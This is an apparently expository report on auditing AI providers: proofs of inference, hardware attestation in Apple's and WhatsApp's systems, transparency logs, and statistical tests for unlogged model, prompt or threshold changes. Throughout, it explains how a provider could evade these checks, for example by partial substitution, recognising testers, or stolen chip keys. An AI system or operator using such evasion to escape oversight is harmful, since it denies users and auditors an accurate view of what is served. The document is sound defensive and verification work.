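### Unsigned fields in API responses

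APIs already return some of this information without signing it. When Schmalbach surveyed the documentation in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported which service tier handled a request, and Amazon's Bedrock also named the model its router chose. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, reported which model answered after a fallback. No platform in the survey offered a full record of how it handled a request.

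Song lists a "backend fingerprint" among the fields that such APIs return. OpenAI has used the name system_fingerprint for a short code that identifies the setup behind a response. A customer who sees the code change between two answers has reason to rerun her tests, but she can't tell from the code alone whether the company changed the weights, the prompt or only the hardware.

These fields also can't serve as evidence against the provider. The encrypted connection assures the customer that the code came from OpenAI, but she and OpenAI share the keys that protect the data, so she could have forged any recording of it. Only the provider can make its signature, so adding one to an existing field, along with a log entry number and the two hashes, would turn that field into a receipt.

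### Proving the computation

An outsider can't tell an honest receipt from a dishonest one, so a stronger link has to rest on something other than the provider's word. Attestation relies on a key built into the processor, and statistical tests compare many answers. A preprint by one independent researcher, Song, tries to prove the computation mathematically.

Customers of a closed model can't check an answer by rerunning the request, because they never get the weights, the hidden prompt or the random numbers used. Full proofs of a model's arithmetic keep those secret, but they usually cover a simplified integer version of the model, not the floating-point calculation that the provider ran. Song reports that the most efficient of these proof systems takes 71 to 93 times as long as the model takes to read the prompt.

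In FlashProve-Next, the provider first publishes a hash that commits it to the weights, the number formats, the hidden prompts and the rule for choosing tokens. It then serves requests normally while software records intermediate results. After the response, the provider commits to this recording in a Merkle tree. The provider uses a hash of the commitments, the request and the response to choose random pieces of the calculation, and proves that each piece is correct up to rounding error. The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing about the secret data beyond the fact that the statement is true. Anyone can check it on an ordinary computer.

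If at least half of the computation is wrong, the chance that 105 random samples all miss the errors is at most 0.5^105, or 2^-105. A dishonest provider can retry until it passes, so Song allows for 2^64 attempts, which raises the chance to at most 2^-41. The provider has to pass this test separately for the computation on the input, the computation on the generated text and the choice of tokens, which makes 315 samples in all. The tests are separate because generating a 500-token answer to a 10,000-token prompt takes only about 5% of the computation, so a provider could generate the whole answer with a cheaper model and still have well under half of the total computation wrong.

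Below the threshold, the proof guarantees nothing. With the default settings, a provider can skip just under half of the computation in each part, or replace just under half of the generated tokens, and always pass. Stricter thresholds cost more to prove:

| Wrong computation must stay below | Samples | Relative proving cost |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 315 | 1 |
| 30% | 615 | 1.95 |
| 20% | 981 | 3.1 |
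| 10% | 2,073 | 6.6 |

Song chose the default with money-saving cheats in mind, which usually affect most of the computation. When Song's test provider secretly ran the same small model at lower precision, about 68% of the computation was outside the tolerance, and with a substituted model, 82% was. A provider that wants to influence what users read needs to change far less of it, because replacing a few words can reverse the meaning of an answer. Song explicitly leaves small changes to the output out of scope.

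The system prompt gets stronger protection, because every proof checks the committed prompt in full. If Lindholt added a line to the prompt without publishing a new commitment, it couldn't produce a valid proof. Song keeps prompts in a small part of the commitment, so an edit leaves the large commitment to the weights unchanged. However, the current version has to redo a setup proof after each edit that would otherwise be needed only once. This proof took 3,624 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU) for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so twenty prompt edits a day would keep that GPU busy for about 20 hours. Song leaves a faster update for later work.

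A proof of this kind would also need the log. Without it, Lindholt could give one customer a separate commitment, to a configuration with a different prompt, and every proof the customer received would still verify. If each log entry contained the commitment, the customer could check that hers matched the public one.

Proving a single response from the 0.6-billion-parameter model took about 450 seconds of GPU time with the faster of two versions. That version relies on an outside source of randomness, and cheating has about a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding, compared with one in a trillion for the full version. Song has also not yet finished the argument that the faster version keeps the provider's data secret. The full version, on a less powerful GPU, took 3,878 seconds for a 152-token sequence and produced a proof of about 150 MB.

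Commercial models are much larger, so a provider could prove at most an occasional response. A randomness beacon could pick which responses to prove after Lindholt had sent them. By then the receipts would have fixed the text of every response, so Lindholt couldn't substitute one that was easier to prove.

An honest provider's proofs can also fail. Song found no errors outside the tolerance in 392,928 pieces of honest computation from two small models. But with a default setting of PyTorch, the software that ran the models, most of the results in two kinds of operation were outside the tolerance, in one model by a factor of up to 31. A provider therefore has to commit to the exact arithmetic its machines use, or honest answers will fail the proof.

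The proof doesn't cover the refusal that started the customer's complaint. Song's first version covers the main model but not separate classifiers, which would need their own commitments and proofs. If a classifier blocks a question before the model runs, the customer gets only a code for the policy that applied. Lindholt could lower the classifier's threshold from 0.85 to 0.60 without logging it, and this version of the proof wouldn't expose the change.

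## Hardware attestation checked against a log

Song's proof leaves out the refusal classifier, but attestation can cover all the software on a server, including classifiers. In an attestation, a processor uses a built-in key to sign a statement of what software the machine has loaded. The user's device can compare that statement with a public log and refuse to send anything to a machine whose software isn't listed. Apple and WhatsApp run AI services this way, so a missing log entry stops them from working.

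### How a device checks a server

Suppose Lindholt moved its chatbot to processors that support attestation. Each conversation would begin like this:

1. When the server starts, the processor hashes the first software it loads. This hash is the measurement. That software then measures each further piece, such as the classifier or the file with the system prompt, before loading it.
2. The server creates a new pair of keys in memory that the processor encrypts and Lindholt's staff can't read.
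3. The customer's app sends the server a random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurements, a hash of the server's public key and the random number.
5. The app checks the signature, using a certificate from the chip maker that it already trusts. It also checks the random number and looks for every measurement in the log.
6. If everything matches, the app encrypts the customer's question with the server's public key. Otherwise it sends nothing.

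```
report = Sign(chip key, measurements || SHA-256(server's public key) || random number)
```

Without the hash of the public key, Lindholt could put an ordinary server in front of an attested one, pass on the genuine report and read the question. The random number stops Lindholt from replaying an old report. The log lookup is necessary because a genuine chip will sign a report for any software, even software no outsider knows about.

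Under this scheme, Lindholt has to log a change before serving it. If Lindholt moved the threshold from 0.85 to 0.60 without logging the change, the threshold file's measurement would be missing from the log and customers' apps would stop connecting. This works only if the app, which Lindholt also writes, makes these checks.

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. According to Apple's announcement, *Private Cloud Compute*, an append-only log holds the measurements of all code that runs on the servers. A device encrypts its request only for servers whose attested measurements match a release in the log. The servers run only code that Apple has signed, can't load more code while running and have no remote shell, so an engineer can't log in to a live server and alter its program.

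Apple promised to publish the software image of every release within 90 days of logging it, or sooner if the relevant software update came out first. Outsiders can then check the image against the log. But Apple could use a release for a month and replace it before any outsider had seen its image. The log would still show that the release had existed, and Apple would still be committed to publishing the image.

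Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools that let researchers list the releases, check that the log is consistent, download the images and run a slightly modified node on a Mac with demonstration models. Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the one that checks attestations on the user's device.

In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) analysed the software on Apple devices and confirmed that it uses the published protocol. But they point out that nobody outside Apple can rebuild the programs from source and get identical files. Researchers can therefore match an image to the log, but they can't confirm that the source code they read produced it. They have to work backwards from machine code, which Apple ships without the labels that would make it easier to read.

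Apple also tries to stop anyone from steering a chosen user's request to a compromised node. The device leaves identifying information out of the routing data and authorizes each request with a one-time token designed to be unlinkable to the user. Another company relays the request, so Apple's servers never see the user's IP address. The load balancer picks a small group of nodes for each request without knowing who sent it, so it can't treat particular users differently. The device then encrypts the request so that only those nodes can decrypt it. If Apple had 10,000 nodes and offered each request to ten of them at random, one compromised node could decrypt about one request in a thousand, and the attacker couldn't choose whose.

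For a configuration log, this design would make it much harder to target one journalist with a variant, which outsiders can't catch by sampling. But Dittmar and colleagues were able to use the same "one-time" token for two to five requests. They also found that a node has enough information to work out which requests came from the same user, but not who that user is.

### Settings that change while a node is running

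A measurement of the code doesn't cover settings that the code reads later. Apple's security guide has a page on these settings, which its contents list describes as "runtime-configurable properties and cloud-distributed assets" that manage a node's behaviour between restarts. An appendix covers the programs that read them. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks revisions of companies' documents, reproduces the contents list and dates the guide's reorganised version to July 7, 2026.

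Apple can therefore change some of a node's behaviour without restarting it. The contents list doesn't name the settings, and Apple's 2024 promise to log every measurement refers to code. If a setting could loosen a filter or switch to another model without a new log entry, Apple could silently update a fully attested node.

Dittmar and colleagues found a case in which the nodes did not behave as the published code suggested. The source code includes a check on the signature of the long-lived token that devices use to obtain one-time tokens. When they overwrote that signature with zeros, the nodes still answered, so the check seems to be switched off. After they reported their findings, Apple clarified its documentation but did not change the protocol or the checks, according to slides they presented in June 2026. An entry in Lindholt's log would record whether such a check was switched on.

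The log also didn't help them find out whether Apple had changed its model. Apple does not give outsiders access to the model, so they repeated some of their requests between December 2025 and early March 2026. They got the same results, even though Apple had announced a new model in January. The name they used to request the model, instruct_server_v1.base, would not necessarily change if Apple replaced the weights.

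### Prompt hashes in WhatsApp's Private Processing

WhatsApp's owner, Meta, announced Private Processing in April 2025. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes it as an optional way to use AI on private messages, such as summarising them, without letting Meta or WhatsApp read them. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the summarisation service that year, and its *Public Report* (2025) states that Cloudflare, a separate company, keeps transparency logs of signed artifacts, including software images and hashes of the language model's prompts. No known system in use comes closer to a configuration log for prompts.

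According to Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview* (2025, updated October 2026), the company keeps a separate series of entries for each kind of artifact, including the software, the language model, the prompts, the thresholds for "integrity checks" and a list of trending topics. Meta often uses "integrity" to mean enforcing its content rules, so these thresholds are probably the counterpart of Lindholt's refusal threshold.

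Before Meta deploys a new prompt, it sends the prompt's hash to Cloudflare, which signs it together with a timestamp and a number that increases with each entry. The server loads the prompt only if it comes with this signature. When a phone connects, the server's attestation covers the signatures for everything it has loaded, including prompts, and the phone refuses the connection if a required signature is missing.

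The attestation is thus like a chip-signed receipt for the whole configuration. WhatsApp users who turn on the feature can export a report containing their request, the response, the attestation and Cloudflare's signature. If Lindholt had such a system, the customer whose question about garden chemicals was refused could show which threshold file was on the server that handled it.

Outsiders can learn when Meta submitted a new prompt, because Cloudflare's public interface shows each entry and its time, but they can't read the prompt. Meta releases software images to eligible researchers but classes prompts and model weights as private. It has given no date for releasing them, so outsiders may never see the contents behind the hashes. If the hashes are unsalted, someone with an exact copy of a leaked prompt could at least confirm that it was genuine.

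Logged artifacts also expire, the base software image after weeks and models after months. Meta can withdraw one sooner by adding it to a revocation list, which it publishes every three hours. A valid signature therefore shows that Meta logged a prompt and may still use it, but not that it is the newest one. Meta could apparently switch between two unexpired, unrevoked prompts without a new log entry.

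Cloudflare's log is also simpler than Lindholt's. According to a footnote in the white paper, it isn't a Merkle tree. Phones check Cloudflare's signature instead of an inclusion proof, and there is no root hash that outsiders could use to detect a change to an old entry. Cloudflare is independent of Meta, which makes secret changes less likely, but outsiders still have to trust Cloudflare not to make them.

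### What two security reviews found

Meta hired two security firms, NCC Group and Trail of Bits, to review the system before launch. NCC Group spent 115 person-days and reported 21 findings. Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks and reported 28 findings, eight of high severity (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing*). By the final report, Meta had fully fixed 16 of the 28, including six of the high-severity ones, and partly fixed four. The reviewers found no indication that Meta could read users' data on the servers.

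Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes one serious flaw, in which the system loaded configuration files after it had taken the measurement. The files contained environment variables, which are settings that an operating system passes to a program and that can determine what other code the program loads. Someone who controlled the host machine could have used these variables to compromise the server while its measurement still matched the log. Meta fixed the flaw. A provider that measured its chatbot's code but let the code fetch its threshold from an ordinary database would leave a similar gap.

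WhatsApp's apps also didn't check that an attestation was fresh. Anyone who stole a server's temporary key could have used it with the server's old attestation report to pose as that server on an unprotected machine. NCC Group listed a missing freshness check among its most notable findings too. Meta has since fixed the apps, which now send a random number and reject any report that doesn't contain it.

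Three more flaws would have kept researchers from compiling a full list of the software images that handled users' data. For example, entries didn't expire, and the apps didn't enforce the separation between series. Meta fixed these as well. Outsiders also can't rebuild the images from public source code, a related problem to which Meta had no quick answer. Hess and colleagues advised Meta to publish as much source code as possible, work towards reproducible builds and commit to a maximum delay between logging an image and releasing it. The 2026 white paper offers researchers the images to inspect and run, and gives 90 days as the typical delay when a supplier's unpublished security fix is involved.

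The reviewers also criticised Meta for storing model files as pickles, a format that can run code when a program opens the file. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) had earlier mentioned an attack by the firm's researchers that used a pickle to swap a model's weights as the model loaded. A log entry for a "model" in this format could therefore hide a change to the software. Meta now uses a format that holds only weights.

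### What the logs cover

| Part of the configuration | Private Cloud Compute | Private Processing |
|---|---|---|
| Server software | logged, images public within 90 days | logged, images open to eligible researchers |
| Model weights | protected against tampering, but Apple's logging promise refers to code | hash logged, weights private |
| System prompt | at least partly sent by the user's device | hash logged, text private |
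| Safety thresholds | not mentioned in the logging promise | logged as thresholds for integrity checks |
| Sampling defaults | sent by the user's device | no series of their own |

Apple's devices send the prompt, the name of the requested model and the sampling settings with each request, and Dittmar and colleagues were able to change the system prompt from a Mac. Researchers can therefore look for changes to that part of the configuration on their own devices, as two developers did when they found the hidden marker in Claude Code. The software on the device also decides whether to send a request to the cloud, and Dittmar and colleagues report that it doesn't tell the user what it decides.

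Google announced a comparable service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It runs Gemini models in protected environments on Google's own chips, and the user's device checks an attestation before it connects. Google does not appear to offer a public log of the prompts, thresholds or model versions the service uses.

The gaps in these systems make sense because the systems are meant to protect users' messages. For that, a provider has to show that the code can't store the messages or send them elsewhere. If that holds, the weights and the prompt can mostly stay secret, since no prompt can open a network connection that the software doesn't allow. But a new prompt or threshold can change every answer while the code stays the same. Apple's bounty programme reflects the same priorities. It pays up to $1 million for an attack that runs the attacker's code on a node and up to $100,000 for a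 way to run code that the attestation doesn't cover, but it has no category for unannounced changes in the model's answers.

When a question in WhatsApp needs current information, the model in Private Processing writes up to five web search queries of up to 100 characters each, and these leave the protected server in plain text. Meta says it builds the model and its prompts to put as little as possible into the queries. These prompts, which outsiders can't read, therefore help determine how much of a conversation leaves the server. Users can see the queries afterwards and can turn web search off.

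Even complete coverage would only identify the software and settings. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with two small test servers that processed photographs. Both had valid attestations and log entries, and they returned byte-identical files for 27 photographs. One also secretly kept about 48 KB of data per photograph, enough for Husain and Nguyen to rebuild the 64 × 64 pixel image the data was computed from. The test used a simulated chip and log instead of Apple's, and they don't claim that Apple secretly keeps such data. Their client accepted any software in the log without examining it. Someone reading that server's code could have found the part that kept the data, which is why the log needs published software images and people who study them.

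An attestation could likewise show that Lindholt's server loaded a file containing the 0.80 threshold, even if the program ignored the file. But Lindholt would have to log that program, and anyone who obtained the image could discover that it ignores the file. This is much riskier for a dishonest provider than signing a false receipt, which gives outsiders nothing to examine.

### The remaining trust in hardware

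All of these checks depend on a chip's key staying inside the chip. NCC Group's full report (2025) notes that the AMD and NVIDIA technologies behind Private Processing are fairly new and have "imperfect track records". AMD doesn't promise protection against some attacks that infer secrets from how a program uses shared parts of the processor. Meta's white paper also acknowledges that data travels unencrypted over the links between its NVIDIA chips, and it excludes collusion with the chip makers from its threat model.

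Physical access is a bigger problem for a configuration log, because the provider being checked owns the machines. Hess and colleagues warn that an advanced attacker may be able to physically extract secrets from a particular AMD chip. Anyone with the chip's signing key could sign reports for software the chip had never run. At the time of the review, WhatsApp's apps would have accepted a suitable AMD chip that didn't belong to Meta. Meta now logs the identities of its authorised machines, which keeps out other people's chips but doesn't protect against a key taken from one of Meta's own.

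Apple makes its own chips for Private Cloud Compute, so the user relies on one company for the processor, the server software and the device that checks them. Apple takes high-resolution photos of the components before sealing each node, and an outside observer monitors the checks at the data centre. Apple (2026) also publishes a yearly report on its controls over the system that sets up the nodes.

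Since the summer of 2026, Apple has been extending Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, with processors from Intel and NVIDIA and a security chip from Google. Apple says in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it keeps an append-only record of all the Google hardware involved. For components that could leak users' data, it requires attestations that rest on at least two independent vendors. Husain and Nguyen observe that this adds independent checks but also more companies, firmware and supply chains that users have to trust. An attacker now has to defeat two vendors to fake an attestation, but a bug in any one vendor's part could still expose data.

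Hiding a looser threshold from all its customers would be harder for a provider than reading one person's messages. The provider could use one stolen chip key on thousands of servers, but every report would then include the same chip's certificate. WhatsApp's exportable reports include that certificate, so users who compared theirs could notice that they all identified the same chip.

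## Testing from outside whether the log is complete

Few AI services offer attestation, and a log by itself can't reveal a change that the provider never entered. Outsiders can look for such changes in the service's answers. A researcher could ask Lindholt's chatbot the same questions on Monday and on Friday, then test whether both sets of answers could plausibly have come from one configuration. If they couldn't, and the log shows no change between the two sessions, she has evidence that the log is incomplete.

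The chatbot's wording is partly random, so an outside tester has to ask each question many times and compare how often different answers appear.

### The two-sample test

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this idea into a statistical test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts, with the same settings, from a reference and from today's API. The reference can be a copy of an open model that she runs herself or the same API a week earlier. The null hypothesis is that, for each prompt, both sources give each possible answer with the same probability.

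The test needs a measure of similarity between two answers, which statisticians call a kernel. Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the researcher has two answers from each day, and treat each word as a token:

- Monday: "Never mix bleach with ammonia" and "Never mix bleach with vinegar"
- Friday: "Please do not mix cleaners" and "Please do not combine cleaners"

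Monday's answers match in four positions, and so do Friday's. No Monday answer matches a Friday answer in any position. The maximum mean discrepancy statistic combines these similarities:

```
statistic = average within Monday + average within Friday
            - 2 × average between the two days
          = 4 + 4 - 2 × 0 = 8
```

If nothing had changed, answers from different days would be about as similar as answers from the same day, and the statistic would be near zero. To judge whether 8 is unusually high, the researcher shuffles the four answers into new pairs, regardless of day, and recalculates. Four answers can be split into two pairs in three ways. The real split gives 8 and the other two each give 0 + 0 − 2 × 2 = −4, so the real split has the highest value.

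A result that extreme would still occur by chance one time in three. If she wants at most a 1% risk of a false alarm, she needs at least five answers from each day, because there are 126 ways to split ten answers into two groups of five. In practice she needs many more, since real answers from the two days separate much less neatly.

This kernel can miss differences because it compares how often each token appears in each position and ignores which tokens occur together. Gao and colleagues chose it because stricter comparisons need more data. For example, a test that looks for identical answers may find no matches in a small sample.

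"Model Equality Testing: Which Model Is This API Serving?" evaluates its test on models altered by storing the weights at lower precision or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made). With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the median detection rate was 77.4%, at a 5% risk of false alarm. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from full precision. It also detected further training more than half of the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. An outsider can therefore sometimes detect new weights without knowing which subject the provider trained the model on.

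In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues compared 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta had released. Eleven differed, including all of Perplexity's, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one small model differed from Meta's about as much as Meta's differed from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed any optimisation that could change the answers. One was Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. Liang, a co-author of the paper, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

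### Partial substitution

A provider can make a change harder to detect by applying it to only some requests. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, mixed answers from a full-precision Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version. When the 8-bit version supplied 20% of the answers, the equality test did no better than chance. On smaller models, it detected the substitution less than 20% of the time even when every answer came from the 8-bit version. A test with a median detection rate of 77.4% can therefore still miss some changes almost every time.

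A test of this kind might well have missed honest mistakes too, such as the routing fault in Claude, which affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests even in its worst hour. Cai and colleagues also found that ordinary benchmarks barely separate the versions. Llama 3 70B answered 78.2% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version answered 77.8%.

### Log-probability tracking

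Some APIs return the log-probability of each token, which is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it, along with the log-probabilities of the most likely alternatives. If an update lowers a token's probability from 60% to 57%, its log-probability moves from −0.51 to −0.56. A tester who could only count answers would need about 6,300 from before the update and 6,300 from after it to detect the difference 80% of the time, at a 1% risk of false alarm.

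Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the letter "x" and request one token of output. They do this ten times for each version, average the log-probability of each token that appears, and take the mean absolute difference between the two versions' averages. They then shuffle the readings to estimate how large that difference would be by chance.

To measure sensitivity, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. A detector's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, so guessing would score 0.5. Log-probability tracking scored 0.915 and the equality test 0.67. At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with log-probability tracking and $146 with the equality test. The benchmark was designed around very small changes, which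 favours a sensitive method, but log-probability tracking could detect even a single training step.

They then checked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They had no record to check these against. When they asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. A public log would have confirmed any suspected changes that the providers had made deliberately.

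Most APIs don't return the log-probabilities this check needs. Chauvin and colleagues got them from only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, and Cai and colleagues list Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock among the services that didn't provide them in March 2025. Providers can also make the check more expensive. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API.

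### Questions on the border between two answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, get similar sensitivity from text alone. They look for "border inputs", where two tokens tie as the model's most likely first output token. Sampling at a very low temperature then greatly magnifies any change that breaks the tie.

If the two tokens' scores differ by g, the odds between them at temperature T are e^(g/T) to 1. When g is 0, each token appears half the time at any temperature. Suppose an update moves g to 0.01. At a temperature of 1, the favoured token then appears 50.2% of the time, a change nobody would notice. At 0.001, the odds are about 22,000 to 1, so the other token almost never appears.

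The tester sends many short random inputs three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that give more than one answer, called border inputs. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one border input for about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. The tester then samples each border input 50 times to establish which answers it gives, repeats a few requests every day, and checks whether any answer has disappeared.

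Sending too few requests a day causes false alarms. With two equally likely answers, three requests all return the same answer a quarter of the time, even if nothing has changed. With eight requests, this happens 0.78% of the time. Chauvin and colleagues used three requests for each of five inputs and averaged the results. On their benchmark, this scored 0.9 and cost $2.20 a year with hourly checks, while the equality test cost $67 to score 0.88.

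A live test checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. It found eight. One matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, which recorded that the company had redirected requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. A configuration log would make it routine to compare detected shifts with recorded changes in this way. The other seven don't prove concealment, because nobody outside the providers knows what happened at those endpoints.

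The method requires setting the temperature, which APIs usually allow and chat apps don't. The silent updates to GPT-4o and Grok happened in apps, where a tester may see only the text of the answers.

### Checking a logged system prompt

If a log publishes more than hashes, a tester can compare the service with a reference built from the entry. Suppose entry 6 contains the full text of Lindholt's new system prompt. The tester sends that prompt with her questions to snapshot 0512 through the API, asks the chat app the same questions, and tests whether the two sets of answers differ.

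*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a cheap test for model substitution, which could reveal a change missing from the log. The test asks a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because models have stable preferences that differ from one model to another, even when told to choose at random. Asking five such questions, with 250 requests in total, costs between $0.003 and $0.048. The test combines the results so that a strong difference on one question is enough to indicate a substitution. It detected most substitutions among 16 models, at a 5% risk of false alarm.

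They also found that different system prompts or settings could trigger the alarm even when the model stayed the same. That would be a false alarm for someone trying to catch a reseller substituting a cheaper model, but it is useful for checking a log, since an unlogged prompt edit is also a violation. But the effect varied widely between models and settings, so Lindholt might change a line about medical advice without affecting which colour the model picks. The tester would do better to ask questions whose answers the logged text should affect. For example, if an entry adds a limit of 100 words per answer, she can count words.

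A mismatch wouldn't prove that Lindholt had logged the wrong prompt, because the app may also use retrieval, a router or a classifier that the API doesn't. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't tell these causes apart. Testing the tools requires separate questions. *AgentProv* (2026) applies a two-sample test to the tools a model selects, comparing how often it makes each choice in a fixed set of situations.

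If a model's weights are open, the tester can run a reference copy herself. *DiFR* (2025) describes a method by Zhu and colleagues that collects one answer per prompt from the API and typically 100 from a local copy of the model. The local copy scores each answer by the probability it assigns to the tokens, and the test checks whether the API's answers rank among the local ones as they would if both came from the same model. OpenAI could use this test to check whether companies that host gpt-oss-120b run it as their log entries state.

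### Three or four false alarms a year

A tester who checks an endpoint every day, with a 1% risk of a false alarm on each test, should expect 365 × 0.01 = 3.65 false alarms a year. The chance of getting through the year without one is 0.99^365, or about 2.6%. Hourly tests would produce about 88 false alarms a year.

A researcher who demands stronger evidence before raising an alarm misses more real changes. Suppose Lindholt's model answers "blue" to a question about colours 50% of the time, and an unlogged update raises this to 60%. The researcher knows the old rate precisely from earlier sampling and repeats the question every day.

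| Risk of false alarm per test | False alarms a year | Chance of missing the update that day (250 requests) | Chance of missing the update that day (1,000 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 1% | 3.65 | 27% | under 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 0.37 | 55% | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 77% | 0.6% |

Quadrupling the number of requests almost removes the trade-off for a change of this size. If a change raised the rate only to 55%, she would need about 1,000 requests to match the results in the 250-request column.

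A remedy that needs fewer requests is to repeat the test with 250 fresh requests after every alarm and act only if the second test also raises an alarm. This reduces false alarms to one in about 27 years and adds roughly 900 requests a year. The chance of detecting the update on any one day falls from 73% to 53%, but if the update stays in place for a week, the chance of missing it on all seven days is about 0.5%.

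Daily testing from outside doesn't work for short-lived changes. A ten-hour edit overlaps a daily test only 42% of the time, so even a perfect test would miss most such edits.

How much an alarm means also depends on how often real changes happen. In the log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues found 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. If that is close to the true rate, a daily test with a 1% false-positive rate that caught every change would still give about four false alarms for each real one. Someone monitoring all 189 endpoints would get about 690 false alarms a year, and publishing each as proof of an incomplete log would wrongly accuse many providers. Chauvin and colleagues therefore used a much stricter rule, reporting a change only if the difference was large in absolute terms and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average.

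### Rare inputs, serving noise and recognised testers

Most of these methods would fail to detect the change in entry 7, because it affects only questions that score between 0.70 and 0.85. If one question in a thousand falls in that range, a tester who sends 250 random questions has a 78% chance of missing all of them, and a single hit would make no statistical difference.

To detect such a change, she needs questions near the threshold. Suppose she has collected 200 questions whose scores are spread evenly from 0.50 to 1.00. She doesn't know the scores, but she can see which questions Lindholt refuses. Raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.85 would turn about 60 refusals into answers, and a shift of 0.01 would change the result for about four questions. Because the classifier normally gives the same question the same score each time, even a few changed results would be good evidence if they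 persist when she asks again. But the main model may also refuse some of the questions by itself, and someone who sends 200 nearly forbidden questions every day may soon lose her account.

Noise in the service can look like an update. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly alter the calculation, as can a different type of chip. Cai and colleagues ran two open models on their own machines with random sampling turned off and put the same 100 questions to commercial APIs. The answers never matched exactly. A tester can measure stable noise in advance and allow for it, but a move to new chips may permanently change the answers without any edit to the weights, prompt or thresholds. Chauvin and colleagues think providers should disclose such changes too, since they affect users whatever the cause. The scope statement that opens Lindholt's log should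 therefore specify whether the log covers the software and hardware that run the model.

An alarm may also come from a fault that the provider doesn't know about, like those that affected Claude in August 2025. A tester could also raise a false alarm if the account she samples from has moved between logged variants, so she should check which variant she has before comparing samples.

A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the testers. An account that sends the letter "x" every hour is easy to spot, and Lindholt could keep serving it the old configuration or stored answers. Chauvin and colleagues reply that this would risk inconsistencies elsewhere and that discovery would damage the provider more than the undisclosed update would have. A tester can also spread her requests over many accounts and hide them among ordinary questions. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes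 random audits in which the provider must prove its computation for selected requests, but even these assume that the provider can't tell auditors from customers. Testers face a legal risk too, since by Abraham and Bucknall's count most providers' terms could restrict such testing.

### Reading the test and the log together

A tester who has a log can interpret her results in ways that the researchers above could not:

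| | The log has an entry for the period | The log has no entry |
|---|---|---|
| **Test detects a change** | The entry may explain it, but the test doesn't confirm the details | Unlogged change, unknown fault, change outside the log's scope or false alarm |
| **Test detects nothing** | The change was too small for the test, or the provider never made it | Consistent with a complete log, but small or rare changes remain possible |

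The log also improves the test. Each entry gives the exact time of a change, so the tester can sample just before and just after it. If her test misses five logged prompt edits in a row, it is probably too weak to find an unlogged one. This calibration works only if the entries are true, so she should also use changes whose effects she can confirm, such as a new tool or a longer maximum answer.

The test checks for omission, the log's weakest point. A single unexplained alarm should lead to a repeat test, preferably by someone else using other accounts, and then to a question to the provider. If several testers find the same lasting change and the provider can't point to a log entry for it, the log is probably incomplete or its scope too narrow. Even that is weaker evidence than two conflicting signed checkpoints.

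A busy log makes alarms harder to interpret. If Lindholt logged twenty changes a day, any of them might seem to explain a difference between daily tests, even if an unlogged edit caused it. Testers should concentrate on configurations that the log shows as unchanged, such as a bank's contracted version or a snapshot served through the API with no system prompt. Lindholt could help by keeping one public endpoint frozen for months and promising in the log not to change it. Any confirmed change there would contradict the log, although finding no change would be little evidence about the chat app.

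## What a logged change tells a verifier

In late June a journalist hears that Lindholt's chatbot has become more willing to answer questions about mixing cleaning products. She finds entry 7 in the log, which records that the refusal threshold rose from 0.70 to 0.85 on June 16. She wants to write that Lindholt loosened its filter and that this is why people now get answers.

### From an entry to an explanation

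Her sentence rests on four premises, and each needs its own support.

| Premise | What supports it | What she has left without it |
|---|---|---|
| The entry is in the log | inclusion proof and signed checkpoint | a document that Lindholt could replace |
| Everyone sees that log | witness signatures, compared checkpoints | a statement to her, perhaps not to the auditor |
| The entry matches what Lindholt served | attestation or, more weakly, receipts and outside tests | Lindholt's claim about its own servers |
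| The change explains the behaviour | running the old and new configurations on the same questions | two events close together in time |

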